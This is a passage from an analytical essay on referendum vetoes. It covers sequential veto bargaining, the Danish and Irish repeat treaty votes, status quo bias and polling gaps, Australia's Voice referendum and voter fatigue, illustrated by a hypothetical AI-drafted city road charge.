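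A city could also combine these rules. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, by Bowen and colleagues, shows that budgets that always lapse and budgets that always continue both typically lead to inefficient spending over time. It finds that more flexible rules, including ones that tie spending to circumstances, can solve the problem. After a "No", for example, the city could keep funding the night buses using a formula based on fuel prices and passenger numbers.

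If officials could change that formula whenever they drafted a new road charge, they would soon learn to make the alternative unpleasant. The city could reduce this risk by asking voters to approve the formula separately, at least a year before the first proposal that depended on it.

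## What can the proposer learn from a rejection?

Suppose voters in the road-pricing city reject the €5 charge by 54 percent to 46, and the officials want to try again. Some "No" voters want free entry whatever the details. Others would accept a charge but think €5 is too much or the night buses start too late. Others distrust the mayor, or don't want an AI system writing the rules. A few would accept €5 but expect a better offer next year. Officials might need to drop the scheme, redraft it, find someone else to present it or ask again, and they can't tell which from the result alone.

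Officials can learn from a defeat only if they were unsure what voters wanted. If they knew exactly, as in Romer and Rosenthal's one-offer model, they would never lose. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) describes a proof by David Primo that extra rounds of offers make no difference in that case, because nobody can mislead anyone about what they would accept.

### Holding out for a better offer

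The political scientist Charles Cameron modelled a president who can veto a bill and a Congress that can then send him a milder one. Cameron and McCarty give a numerical example that also works for a road charge. Suppose officials want to charge €5 but don't know whether the median citizen prefers a charge of €3 or €1.25. Either citizen would accept €2.50 over free entry, but only the one who prefers €3 would accept €5. If there is only one vote, the officials should propose €5 when the chance that the median citizen prefers €1.25 is below half.

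If a second vote is possible, they could try €5 first and fall back on €2.50. But the second vote might never happen, perhaps because an election removes the officials. The €3 citizen, if she expects the concession, faces these outcomes:

| Her vote on €5 | Resulting charge | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | €5 | €2 |
| "No", and a second vote follows | €2.50 | €0.50 |
| "No", and no second vote follows | Free entry | €3 |

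If the chance of no second vote is above 60 percent, she votes "Yes" to €5. If officials then lose the vote, they can be certain that the median citizen wants €1.25, and they cut the charge. Below 60 percent, she would do better to reject €5, even though she prefers it to free entry. Cameron calls this a *strategic veto*. Once a strategic veto is worthwhile, officials can't easily tell a citizen who dislikes €5 from one who is waiting for €2.50.

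The possibility of a second vote can also make officials bolder. When the chance of no second vote is exactly 60 percent, opening with €5 is worthwhile for them as long as the €1.25 citizen is no more than 62.5 percent likely. With only one vote, that limit is 50 percent. In a system with repeat votes, some defeats would therefore be deliberate tests of the electorate, so a high rejection rate would not prove that the AI drafts badly.

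American presidents seem to gain from their vetoes. Cameron found that Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the vetoed bills it passed again, according to a summary of his book, adambrown.info's *Cameron*. That figure leaves out the bills Congress abandoned. His model also predicts that vetoes of important bills become rarer at the end of a legislative session, when there is no time left for a better offer. By the same reasoning, the last vote before the officials leave office may best reveal what residents will accept.

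Some proposers aren't trying to learn anything. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, tests Cameron's account against a rival in which Congress deliberately passes bills that the president will veto, to show outside audiences where each side stands. A council could likewise embarrass the mayor by putting a road charge on the ballot that it knows voters will reject, and it would learn nothing from the defeat.

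### When "No" leads to a higher charge

Cameron's officials lower the charge after a defeat, but *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that a proposer may do better by raising it.

In their model, the proposer can keep making offers until one passes, and everyone loses little by waiting. Suppose the median citizen's ideal charge is either €2 or €3.50 (0.4 or 0.7 on the line), entry is free, and the officials still want €5. The safe offer is €4 (0.8), the highest charge that both citizens would accept. The officials might instead try to get €5 from the €3.50 citizen and something lower from the €2 citizen. For this to work, the €3.50 citizen must not prefer the lower charge to €5. A charge of €2 just meets this condition, because €2 and €5 are both €1.50 from her ideal.

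| Approach | Charge if she wants €2 | Charge if she wants €3.50 | Average if €3.50 is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe offer | €4 | €4 | €4 |
| Separate offers | €2 | €5 | €4.40 |

If *p* is the chance that she wants €3.50, separate offers bring an average charge of 2 + 3*p* euros, which is more than €4 when *p* is above two-thirds.

The officials can't get this result by proposing €5 first and then dropping to €2. If €5 failed, they would conclude they were facing the €2 citizen. She would accept €4, so they would have no reason to go as low as €2. The €3.50 citizen can foresee this, so she rejects €5 and waits for €4. The officials end up conceding step by step and do no better than with the safe offer.

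The officials can avoid this by *leapfrogging*, which means starting low. They propose slightly less than €2, and the €2 citizen accepts. The €3.50 citizen votes "No", which convinces the officials that she wants a higher charge, so they propose €5 and stick to it. They have no reason to soften, because the only citizen who would have refused €5 has already accepted the first proposal. Leapfrogging is possible because a resident can find a road charge too low, perhaps because it would not pay for enough buses. A shop could not do this, since every customer prefers a lower price.

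In the two-citizen example, the better approach depends on how likely each citizen is. With a range of possible citizens, leapfrogging and step-by-step concession can both be stable, even when the officials' beliefs about voters are the same. If residents expect officials to soften after every defeat, they gain by refusing, and the officials have to soften. The median citizen then gets roughly the charge she wants, unless her ideal is extreme. If residents expect leapfrogging, the officials do about as well as if they had been able to commit to a plan in advance. Ali and colleagues conclude that norms, or shared expectations about how the bargaining will go, can determine who gains from repeated offers. Under an unfavourable norm, a proposer may do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

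Leapfrogging seems far-fetched for a referendum. A city that lost a vote on a €2 charge and came back with €5 would anger the residents who had thought €2 was too much. But a defeat may not mean that residents want a smaller proposal. They might reject a small charge with two extra buses and approve a larger one with twenty.

### How much does holding out gain?

Experiments can show how people behave when they have a veto and expect another offer. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. If a group rejected the proposal that counted, the pot shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, while the other half needed unanimous agreement, which gave each of them a veto. In theory, a purely self-interested player should accept about 30 percent of the pot under either rule.

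| First round | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
| Offers of about 30% that the recipient rejected | 48% | 64% |
| Lower offers that the recipient rejected | 92% | 100% |

Fewer proposals would pass under unanimity even if students behaved the same way under both rules, because three people have to agree instead of two. The second row shows that students with a veto were also harder to satisfy. Miller and Vanberg suggest that someone who refuses an offer under majority rule risks being left out of the next one, while a veto removes that risk.

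Holding out gained the students very little. In 22 cases under unanimity, students rejected first-round offers averaging 28 percent of the pot and then got second-round offers averaging 32 percent. But the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, so their average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group as a whole lost £2. The veto did protect people. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 percent, whereas under majority rule more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten periods gave one member nothing.

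Tremewan and Vanberg also found more delay under unanimity in an experiment with looser rules about when people could make offers. Miller and Vanberg (2014) found in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Newer theory offers two explanations for the delay. In the model in *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025), people with a veto have to be offered more because they benefit from seeming hard to please. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) show in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* how delay can arise when people commit in advance to a minimum demand.

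These results apply only partly to referendums. The electorate as a whole has a veto, but a single voter among a million has almost no effect on the result and so has little reason to overstate their demands. Organisations that can sway many votes have more reason to do so. A drivers' association might announce that its members will never pay more than €1, even if most of them would settle for €2.

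### Denmark and Ireland vote twice

Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, and Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed it. Each electorate approved the unchanged treaty within a year and a half, after its government had won assurances about how the treaty would apply.

| Treaty | First vote | Second vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | 49.3% "Yes" (June 1992) | 56.7% "Yes" (May 1993) | 83%, then 86% |
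| Lisbon, Ireland | 46.6% "Yes" (June 2008) | 67.1% "Yes" (October 2009) | 53%, then 59% |

Surveys after the first Danish vote found that many "No" voters were content with European economic cooperation but feared losing national sovereignty to a political union. Seven of the eight parties in parliament, including the Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned for a "No", then agreed on a list of exemptions to ask for. In December 1992, the other European leaders agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, parts of justice policy and EU citizenship.

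The Irish "No" was harder to interpret. In a Flash Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 22 percent of "No" voters said they did not know enough about the treaty, which was the most common reason. Another 12 percent wanted to protect Irish identity, and about 6 percent each cited neutrality, taxation and the loss of a guaranteed Irish commissioner. EU leaders promised that every country would keep its commissioner and gave Ireland legal guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. The legal guarantees mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant, which was a reasonable response to voters who had misunderstood it but not to those who understood it and disagreed.

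The concessions may not explain the whole swing. A Social Democrat became Danish prime minister in January 1993, which may have reassured Social Democratic voters who distrusted the previous government. Danes also had reason to fear that the other countries would go ahead without them. In Ireland, unemployment roughly doubled between the two votes, and a second "No" looked much riskier in a banking crisis. Some voters may therefore have changed sides because the alternative had become worse, not because the offer had improved.

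The Danish exemptions seem to have met a real demand. Danes voted to stay out of the euro in 2000 and to keep their justice exemption in 2015. They gave up the defence exemption only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the first "No" had been a passing protest, they would probably have given up the exemptions sooner. Maastricht took effect ten months late and Lisbon eleven, partly because of the rejections and partly because of hold-ups in other countries.

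### Voting until the answer is "Yes"

Many people objected that these governments were asking again until they got the answer they wanted. No government that won its vote on either treaty offered its opponents another vote. If only a "No" can lead to another vote, the proposer needs to win only once, while the opponents have to find money and volunteers for every round. Repetition also weakens the veto, since a bad proposal gets several chances to pass. On the night of Denmark's second vote, a riot broke out in Copenhagen, and police shot and wounded at least 11 people.

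Defenders reply that the voters were judging a new offer and could still refuse it. Banning second votes would have forced Danes who wanted Maastricht with exemptions to choose between the original terms and no treaty. Turnout also rose both times, which we would not expect from exhausted voters, although people can keep voting while losing faith that their vote counts.

The reply is stronger for Denmark than for Ireland, because the Danish government offered voters something substantially different the second time. A city's rules could allow a second vote only if an independent body agreed that the scheme had changed in substance. They could also let opponents force a vote on repeal after a "Yes", so that a "Yes" was no more final than a "No".

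### Getting more out of a "No"

A president can explain a veto, as Barack Obama did when he told Congress he would sign a bill if it came back with his concerns addressed. Voters can't attach a message to a ballot paper, but officials can learn from the size of the defeat. If entry is free and officials propose a €5 charge, residents who want a charge above €2.50 should prefer €5 to the status quo. A 46 percent "Yes" therefore suggests that 46 percent of voters want more than €2.50. If a later vote on €4 gets 49 percent, about 49 percent want more than €2. Assuming opinion is spread evenly around that point and hasn't shifted between votes, a charge just under €3.67 should pass.

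The arithmetic works only if people vote sincerely. When Ali and colleagues extend their model from one veto player to a committee, they assume that the proposer sees whether an offer passed but not how many people voted for it. Once officials can see the margin, even voters who cannot change the result can influence the next offer. A drivers' association that knew €4 would fail could urge even members who would accept it to vote "No" to widen the margin of defeat.

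Surveys can reveal whether people objected to the charge, the buses or the mayor, which the vote margin can't show. But respondents face no penalty for exaggerating, and those who want a better offer may do so. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by Steven Matthews in which a president speaks before Congress drafts a bill. He can credibly reveal whether he is accommodating, but not exactly how far he would go, because a moderate president would gain by sounding like an extreme one. Ordinary survey respondents are probably less calculating. A bigger risk is that officials will interpret the answers to suit themselves. For example, officials who would rather print another leaflet than change the scheme would find "I didn't know enough" a convenient answer, so someone other than the proposer should run the survey.

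Officials can also learn from the threat of a "No" before they finish drafting. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, studied the talks on the proposed EU constitution, which French and Dutch voters later rejected. Governments that had announced a referendum before the talks ended gained more in the final phase if their voters leaned towards the status quo. France announced its referendum only after the talks, too late for a possible "No" to influence them. Early notice did not guarantee approval, since the Dutch voted "No" even though their referendum was public knowledge nine months before the talks ended.

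A proposer may know what would win consent and still not offer it. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of an AI model represented three groups, and each copy was told to get the most for its own group. After one copy publicly requested a plan that would benefit all three groups, another chose which of four plans to put to a unanimous vote. Only 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. In the other 54, the ballots showed that the group facing a loss had blocked the deal, but not that it had already suggested a better one. When the proposing copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of agreements that benefited everyone rose to 31. That is still only about as often as a random choice would have put such a plan to a vote, though a stronger model might do better. A city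 could ask its AI system to count how many groups would gain from each alternative that residents suggest, and publish the counts before officials decide what goes to a vote.

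## Do voters lean towards "No"?

People who run ballot campaigns often assume that "No" starts with an advantage. That assumption combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that voters have a *status quo bias*, a preference for the existing policy that its merits do not explain. The second is that support for a proposal falls during the campaign, and the third is that opinion polls overstate how many people would vote for it.

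Any of these can be true without the others. If residents of the road-pricing city learn in the final month that the buses are already full, support for the charge will fall even if nobody is biased. If a pollster questions many people who never vote, the poll can be wrong even if nobody changes their mind. Status quo bias matters most for false vetoes and is the hardest of these to observe in a real referendum.

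### Keeping what is already there

Laboratory studies can isolate the bias by changing only which option people see as current. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them studying for an MBA, a questionnaire about invented decisions. In a question about dividing a budget between two uses, 18 percent chose a 70–30 split when it was simply one of four listed options, and 52 percent chose it when it was described as the current split. This was one of the largest effects in the study, and the two groups had only 28 and 48 students.

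In another question, students played a water commissioner who had to share water between a town and nearby farms during a drought. The previous commissioner's allocation influenced their decisions but did not fully determine them. On average, students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous figure was 300,000.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their results into a rule of thumb. If a share *N* of people would pick an option from a neutral list, about 0.83*N* pick it when something else is the status quo. A road charge that 55 percent of residents would pick from a neutral list would get about 46 percent in a vote where free entry is the status quo. To win that vote, it would need just over 60 percent support on the neutral list. They also apply the rule to an election between two equally popular candidates, which the incumbent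 would win by 59 to 41, but they call that example a metaphor. Their participants were students who had no money at stake and heard no campaign.

The effect itself seems sound. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with about 600 Americans recruited online and found the bias in three, including the budget question. It found no clear bias in the fourth, which asked people to choose the colour of a car.

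Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell bias from reasonable attachment. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a West German town that had to move because of a mine. Planners offered the townspeople scores of layouts, and they chose one much like the winding layout of the old town. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the old layout was probably inefficient. But the townspeople may have liked it, in which case their choice was not a mistake.

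### Turning down a reform that most people would gain from

Unbiased voters can also reject a good reform. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that this can happen when people know how many will gain but not who. The following example adapts the paper's numerical example to road pricing in a city with 100 residents.

| Residents | Number | Effect of the charge on each | What each expects beforehand |
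|---|---|---|---|
| Bus passengers | 40 | Gains €200 | Gain of €200 |
| Drivers who will gain | 20 | Gains €200 | Loss of €67 |
| Drivers who will lose | 40 | Loses €200 | Loss of €67 |

The charge would leave 60 of the 100 residents better off, and the city as a whole would gain €4,000. But no driver knows in advance whether they will gain or lose. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining €200 and a two-in-three chance of losing €200, an average loss of €67. All 60 drivers sensibly vote "No", and the charge fails by 60 to 40. If they had known how it would affect them, it would have passed by 60 to 40. This result does not depend on drivers being afraid of risk, and it can occur even when everyone knows that a majority would be glad of the charge afterwards.

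Uncertainty can also help a reform to pass. In their second example, again converted to euros, ten residents are sure to gain €300. Of the other 90 residents, 20 will gain €300 and 70 will lose €67, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 therefore expects to gain about €15 on average, so everyone votes "Yes". Afterwards, the 70 losers know that they lost and can vote to repeal the reform.

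Fernandez and Rodrik derive a lean towards the status quo from the difference between these two cases. A majority that regrets a reform after finding out how it affects them can reverse it, but people who reject a reform don't learn how it would have affected them, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. The same lean appears in a fuller model, where workers decide whether to change industries after a tariff cut. Voters who expect a later repeal may also refuse a reform they would have accepted as permanent, because it would not last long enough to justify the effort of adjusting.

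The city could try to win the drivers over by promising refunds to those who lose. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the majority who gained could cancel the refunds once the reform was in place. A later comment on their paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), weakens the case for an asymmetry between adopting and rejecting reforms. A reform encourages people to move into the activities it benefits, and those people then vote to keep it. Some reforms that a fully informed majority would have rejected may therefore survive.

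Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey as evidence. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. The cases fit the theory, but they are few and were chosen because the reforms succeeded.

An AI system might reduce this uncertainty by estimating a scheme's effect on each household. In the first example, accurate estimates would lead voters to pass the scheme instead of rejecting it. The second scheme also makes the city better off, by about €4,300 in total, and would pass without the estimates. With them, 70 residents would know that they were going to lose and would vote it down. Better personal information makes votes match people's interests more closely, but whether it reduces false vetoes depends on how the gains are spread.

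### How often the polls get it wrong

Proposals for change usually win a majority of the votes in national referendums, which suggests that voters don't have a strong general preference for existing policy. Just before Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the EU, the political scientists Fisher and Renwick looked at 268 national referendums held in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland. Change won a majority in 186 of them (69 percent), although turnout and other thresholds voided many of these majorities. But governments tend to call referendums they expect to win, so a high success rate does not rule out a bias toward "No".

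Comparing polls with results avoids part of this problem. For 99 of the referendums, Fisher and Renwick found polls from the last ten days before the vote. The status quo did 3.3 percentage points better than the average of those polls. Nineteen of the polls missed by more than ten points, some because they were of poor quality or because hardly anyone was following the campaign. Without these, the gap fell to 1.5 points. It was 1.7 points in the 20 votes where polls put support for change between 45 and 55 percent.

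Even a small average gap could decide a close vote, but a lead in the polls usually held. Fisher and Renwick write that change won 12 of the 16 votes in which it polled between 50 and 60 percent, though their table lists only 15 such votes, three of them defeats. Change won two of the 19 votes in the table in which it polled between 40 and 50 percent. Upsets went both ways, slightly more often against change.

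Some of the coding is open to dispute. Fisher and Renwick count Greece's 2015 vote on its creditors' bailout terms as a defeat for change, because a majority refused the terms. One reader of their analysis objected that refusing them was nearly equivalent to leaving the euro, which would have been a much bigger change. When it is uncertain what would follow a "No" vote, it can be unclear which option is the status quo.

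### When support fades, and when it doesn't

Polls from the last ten days miss whatever happened earlier in the campaign. *Don't trust your poll lead* (Renwick, 2014) updates a comparison by the political scientist Lawrence LeDuc that uses polls from up to a month before the vote. Support for "Yes" fell in 23 of 34 referendums and rose in 11, and the falls added up to 13 times as much as the rises. *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?* (Jarvis, 2013) used California polls from 1997 to 2010 to check the local belief that support falls during campaigns, and found it surprisingly accurate.

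Renwick's main explanation is that voters who remain unsure choose what they know. A reform can sound attractive in a survey but raise doubts once people think about it. Polls in Ireland had favoured abolishing the Senate for years, but voters kept it in 2013 because many came to fear giving the government too much power. Their decision might reflect status quo bias or a sound judgement that they had not needed to make until then.

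Support tends to hold up when people have already made up their minds, as they had about a Scottish parliament in 1997, when the polls barely moved. It also tends to hold up when voters come to see the existing situation as the risky one, as many did in the repeat votes on EU treaties. Support can even grow when a campaign against the political establishment gathers momentum, especially if voting "Yes" seems safe. New Zealand's 1992 vote on electoral reform had the largest rise in support in Renwick's data. Most politicians opposed the reform, and a "Yes" would only lead to another referendum a year later.

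A city that puts an unfamiliar road charge to a vote should therefore expect to lose some early support. The drop should be smaller if residents have argued about the charge for years, or if congestion is so bad that doing nothing looks worse than the charge.

### Popular in surveys, close at the ballot box

The largest gaps appear when researchers compare votes with general surveys about an issue instead of polls about a particular measure. Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw compared votes on about 200 American state ballot measures with estimates of opinion in the same state. Robinson put the correlation at 0.6 to 0.7 in an interview, *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022). Surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to which measures are popular, but not to the size of the majority. In Nevada, an estimated 86 percent of people supported background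 checks for all gun sales, but a 2016 measure requiring checks on private sales got 50.4 percent of the vote.

Liberal and conservative proposals both lost support in this way. Measures requiring parents' consent for a minor's abortion did worse than surveys suggested, as did measures on gun control and the minimum wage. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, notes that surveys sample adults in general, who are somewhat more liberal than voters. That could explain the gap for gun control but not for parental consent.

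Morris also reports that surveys tend to understate support for unpopular policies. A simple lean towards "No" would reduce the vote for those policies too, so something else must be contributing. A survey question never quite matches the text of a measure, and this mismatch makes very high and very low survey estimates look too extreme.

Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) conclude in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* that status quo bias probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. In survey experiments in 2022, they questioned about 6,000 people on four policies, using the usual survey wording, wording that emphasised a change from current law, or the language of a ballot measure. The effect did not always go in the direction they predicted. The laboratory rule of thumb also explains only part of the gap. It would reduce Nevada's 86 percent to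 about 71, which is still far above the actual vote.

Votes on carbon taxes are the evidence closest in subject to a road charge. Jabberwocking's *Surprise! Surveys Are “Unreliable Guides” to Actual Voting Patterns* quotes a 2019 study of Washington State, where voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, the study estimated that support for the second measure was 20 points lower in Washington than in other states. The gap could exist because people elsewhere had not been through the campaigns, or because the tax would not have applied to them.

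Some surveys do match the vote. According to a commentary in The Fulcrum, 86 percent of Maine's voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections, more than the 79 percent who had supported the idea in a national survey.

### The question on the paper and the arguments around it

Officials choose the words on a ballot, so it matters whether wording alone can produce a "No". In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned people different wordings of five policies on the rights of minority groups. Presenting one side as the status quo changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the least informed people were affected most. Robinson similarly reports that in his own experiments, most of the people who changed position were unsure or only weakly in favour.

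Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz reach a different conclusion in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2018). In their two survey experiments, arguments against a measure increased "No" votes, but arguments in favour did not increase "Yes" votes. They attribute the advantage of "No" to negative arguments being more persuasive, and reject the idea that uninformed voters start out opposed.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same campaign, but they need different remedies. If wording is the problem, an independent body could write the question, though it would still have to choose between "Should drivers pay €5 to enter the centre?" and "Should a €5 charge replace free entry?" Both are accurate, but the second makes it clearer what a "No" would mean. A neutral question will not help much if the problem is negative arguments, and neither will giving both sides equal space in the official leaflet.

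Long proposals may face an extra penalty. In *Complex ballot propositions, individual voting behavior, and status quo bias*, Zohal Hessami and Sven Resnjanskij measured the complexity of Swiss proposals by the length of the official explanation. When complexity was one standard deviation higher, the "No" share was 5.3 percentage points higher, though the effect was smaller after they accounted for who chose to vote. An AI system could quickly draft a 300-page proposal, but its length might lose votes even if every page improved the policy.

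### Do voters learn as the vote approaches?

A late fall in support would be good news if the people who stopped supporting the proposal had learned something. Petitpas and Sciarini, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (2025), surveyed a new sample of people on each of the last 40 days of four campaigns. Two were on Californian proposals to legalise sports betting, one in Native American casinos (Proposition 26) and the other online (Proposition 27). The other two were on Swiss votes about a minimum tax for multinational companies and a climate law.

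The researchers asked people how far they agreed with three arguments for each measure and three against, without saying which side used which argument. They called a vote consistent if it matched the person's answers. As polling day approached, fewer people answered "don't know", and the share of consistent votes rose in all four campaigns.

| Measure | Consistent votes, whole period | Result |
|---|---|---|
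| Swiss climate law | 56% | 59% "Yes" |
| Swiss minimum tax | 44% | 79% "Yes" |
| Proposition 26 | 38% | 67% "No" |
| Proposition 27 | 60% | 82% "No" |

These figures rest on a strict standard, because the researchers counted anyone who was undecided or had mixed views on the arguments as inconsistent. Even so, most votes on Proposition 26 did not match voters' opinions at the end of the most expensive initiative campaign in California's history. The Democratic Party had taken no position on it, so the party's supporters lacked their usual guide.

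The study makes it harder to treat every late move to "No" as a bias, since people were on average better able to connect their votes to their views. But each person answered only once during the campaign, so the study can't show whether the people who moved were the ones who had learned. Inconsistent votes also don't necessarily help "No". Voters cast many of them on the Swiss minimum tax, which passed easily.

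### Australia's Voice referendum

On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to recognise Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the constitution by creating a Voice, a body that could advise parliament and the government on matters affecting them. Polls in late 2022 had typically put support at around 60 percent or more among people with an opinion, but only 40 percent voted "Yes", and "No" won in all six states.

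The drift here was about 20 points, much larger than the average in Fisher and Renwick's data. But the final polls had "No" clearly ahead, so voters and politicians had good reason to expect the result. Voting is compulsory in Australia and turnout was about 90 percent, so a difference between the people polled and the people who voted can explain very little of the drift.

As support declined, the National Party came out against the Voice in November 2022, and the Liberal Party, the main opposition, did so in April 2023. Many conservative voters therefore had a party telling them to vote "No". Opponents also used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no". Much about the Voice was unknown to voters because Parliament would have decided its membership and powers later.

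The slogan appealed to the caution that Renwick describes, but that caution was not necessarily irrational. Only another referendum could have removed the Voice from the constitution, and Australians had approved just 8 of the 44 amendments previously put to them. Voters who might have accepted an advisory body as an experiment had reason to hesitate over one that would be so hard to remove. Parliament could still have created the body by ordinary law, but the government chose not to after the defeat, so people who wanted a Voice outside the constitution did not get one.

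Whether rejecting the Voice was a false veto depends on what it would have achieved, which nobody can observe. Much of any benefit would have gone to Indigenous Australians, who make up about 4 percent of the population. Remote communities where most residents are Indigenous generally voted "Yes". Even without status quo bias, the Voice could have been rejected if it offered Indigenous Australians a large benefit and everyone else expected it to harm them slightly.

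### From a swing to a false veto

A swing towards "No" can cause a false veto only if it changes the result. Nevada's background check measure did 35 points worse than the surveys suggested and still passed, but losing one point would defeat a scheme with 50.5 percent support.

Fisher and Renwick's table lists 34 referendums in which change polled between 40 and 60 percent, and change failed to win a majority in 20 of them. One can make a rough calculation from these by assuming that all of a measured swing was bias and adding it back to the "Yes" share in each vote.

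| Points added to "Yes" | Source of the figure | Defeats that become majorities | Share of the 34 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Final polls, without the largest misses | 4 | 12% |
| 3.3 | Final polls, all 99 referendums | 7 | 21% |
| 5 | Wording experiment, low end | 10 | 29% |
| 8 | Wording experiment, high end | 13 | 38% |

The first two rows are more realistic because they come from real votes. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule of thumb would also reverse 13 results, but like the wording experiments, it leaves out the campaign, in which voters hear from parties and other groups they trust. All four figures describe close contests, so the share would be lower across all proposals, including those that win or lose easily.

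These figures are also upper limits on the false vetoes that a lean of each size could cause, because they assume that every reversed proposal would have made citizens better off. The seven votes in the second row include Norway's rejection of EU membership in 1994, Denmark's rejection of the euro in 2000 and Portugal's rejection of legal abortion in 1998. Whether Norway's vote counts as a false veto depends on whether one thinks the country should have joined. Portugal's voters backed legal abortion nine years later, which suggests a harmful delay to those who support it and a welcome one to those who do not. The field evidence is therefore compatible with anything from no false vetoes to about one in five close votes.

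Uncertainty of the kind Fernandez and Rodrik describe could add more to the "No" vote, because it can turn a 60–40 victory into a 60–40 defeat. This wouldn't show up as a gap between polls and results, because drivers who don't know how a charge will affect them would tell a pollster "No" too.

Proposers can also keep the rate low by submitting only measures they expect to pass. In Robinson's data, about 90 percent of measures started with majority support in the surveys, probably because campaigners rarely pay to put an unpopular idea on the ballot. City officials who expected support to fall ten points by the vote would hold back any scheme polling below 60 percent, however good it was.

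## How many proposals can citizens judge?

An AI system that can draft a road charge in an afternoon can also draft rules for parking, school meals and building heights. If residents can veto every proposal, they have to divide their time among them. A resident who spends 20 hours a year on public votes can give an hour each to 20 proposals, but only six minutes each to 200. With an hour she can read the official leaflet and check a few of its claims, but six minutes only leaves time for a summary somebody else wrote.

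### Twenty votes a year in Geneva

Voters in Geneva voted on 20 measures in 2025, 15 in their canton (a Swiss state) and five federal, according to *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026). Geneva is unusual, since all the other cantons together held votes on 82 measures. Federal measures averaged 8.7 a year over the previous decade, usually spread over three or four Sundays. On 29 November 2026, voters decided four federal measures (Aerni, 2026, *Resultate der Volksabstimmung vom 29. November 2026*).

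Turnout in Swiss votes averaged 49.7 percent over five years, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024), but the people who vote change from one voting day to the next. Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland* describes how researchers used anonymous records to follow Geneva's voters across more than 30 voting days. About 10 percent never voted, about 10 percent voted every time, and the other four in five voted only some of the time. Turnout in Geneva is slightly higher than elsewhere, but one of the researchers told Swissinfo that the main findings should hold for the whole country.

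Most Swiss voters therefore cope partly by skipping some votes. Andreas Goldberg, who worked on the Geneva records, sees little harm in this as long as people who skip one vote turn up for others. The legal scholar Léonie Marti objects that the same social groups keep abstaining, some of them because the material overwhelms them. For example, if night-shift cleaners can't get through the leaflet on a road charge and skip the vote, drivers will decide it without them.

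Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained Citizens?*, tested whether people make worse decisions when they vote on more measures. Cantons seem to schedule their own measures without regard to the federal ones, so the same federal measure may appear with five cantonal measures in one canton and none in the next. With five or more cantonal measures on the ballot, people were 2.2 percentage points less likely to know what a federal measure was about. Turnout was 1.9 points higher, perhaps because a longer ballot is more likely to include something a person cares about. "No" votes did not consistently increase. People who had faced many measures over the previous year were, if anything, slightly better informed.

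This is reassuring about 20 measures a year but weak evidence about 200. The knowledge test was also easy, since people passed if they could recall a measure's content after the vote, even if they had no idea whether it would work.

### Tired by the end of the ballot

Most American voters face short lists too. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of the 2024 statewide ballot measures* (2024) lists 159 measures in 41 states, about four per state. California ballots can be much longer. In 2016, San Francisco voters had 17 state and 25 local measures on the same ballot. KPBS's *How To Cope With That 'Too Darn Long' California Ballot* describes a group of friends who divided up the reading and briefed one another at a party.

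On a long ballot, some people answer the first questions and leave others blank, which political scientists call *roll-off*. People may also put less effort into each decision after making many others, which is called *choice fatigue*. Fatigue can cause roll-off or lead people to vote "No" because that keeps things as they are.

Fatigue is hard to measure because the last proposal on a ballot may do badly because it is a bad proposal. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) addresses this by comparing votes on the same statewide proposal in different neighbourhoods. Some neighbourhoods had more local contests on their ballots than others, so the proposal might be one voter's tenth decision and another's twentieth. A consistent difference in how they voted therefore suggests that the number of earlier decisions mattered. Nicholson (2011) describes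 the data as precinct results from San Diego County between 1992 and 2006. Following the same precincts over many elections helps to separate fatigue from lasting differences between neighbourhoods.

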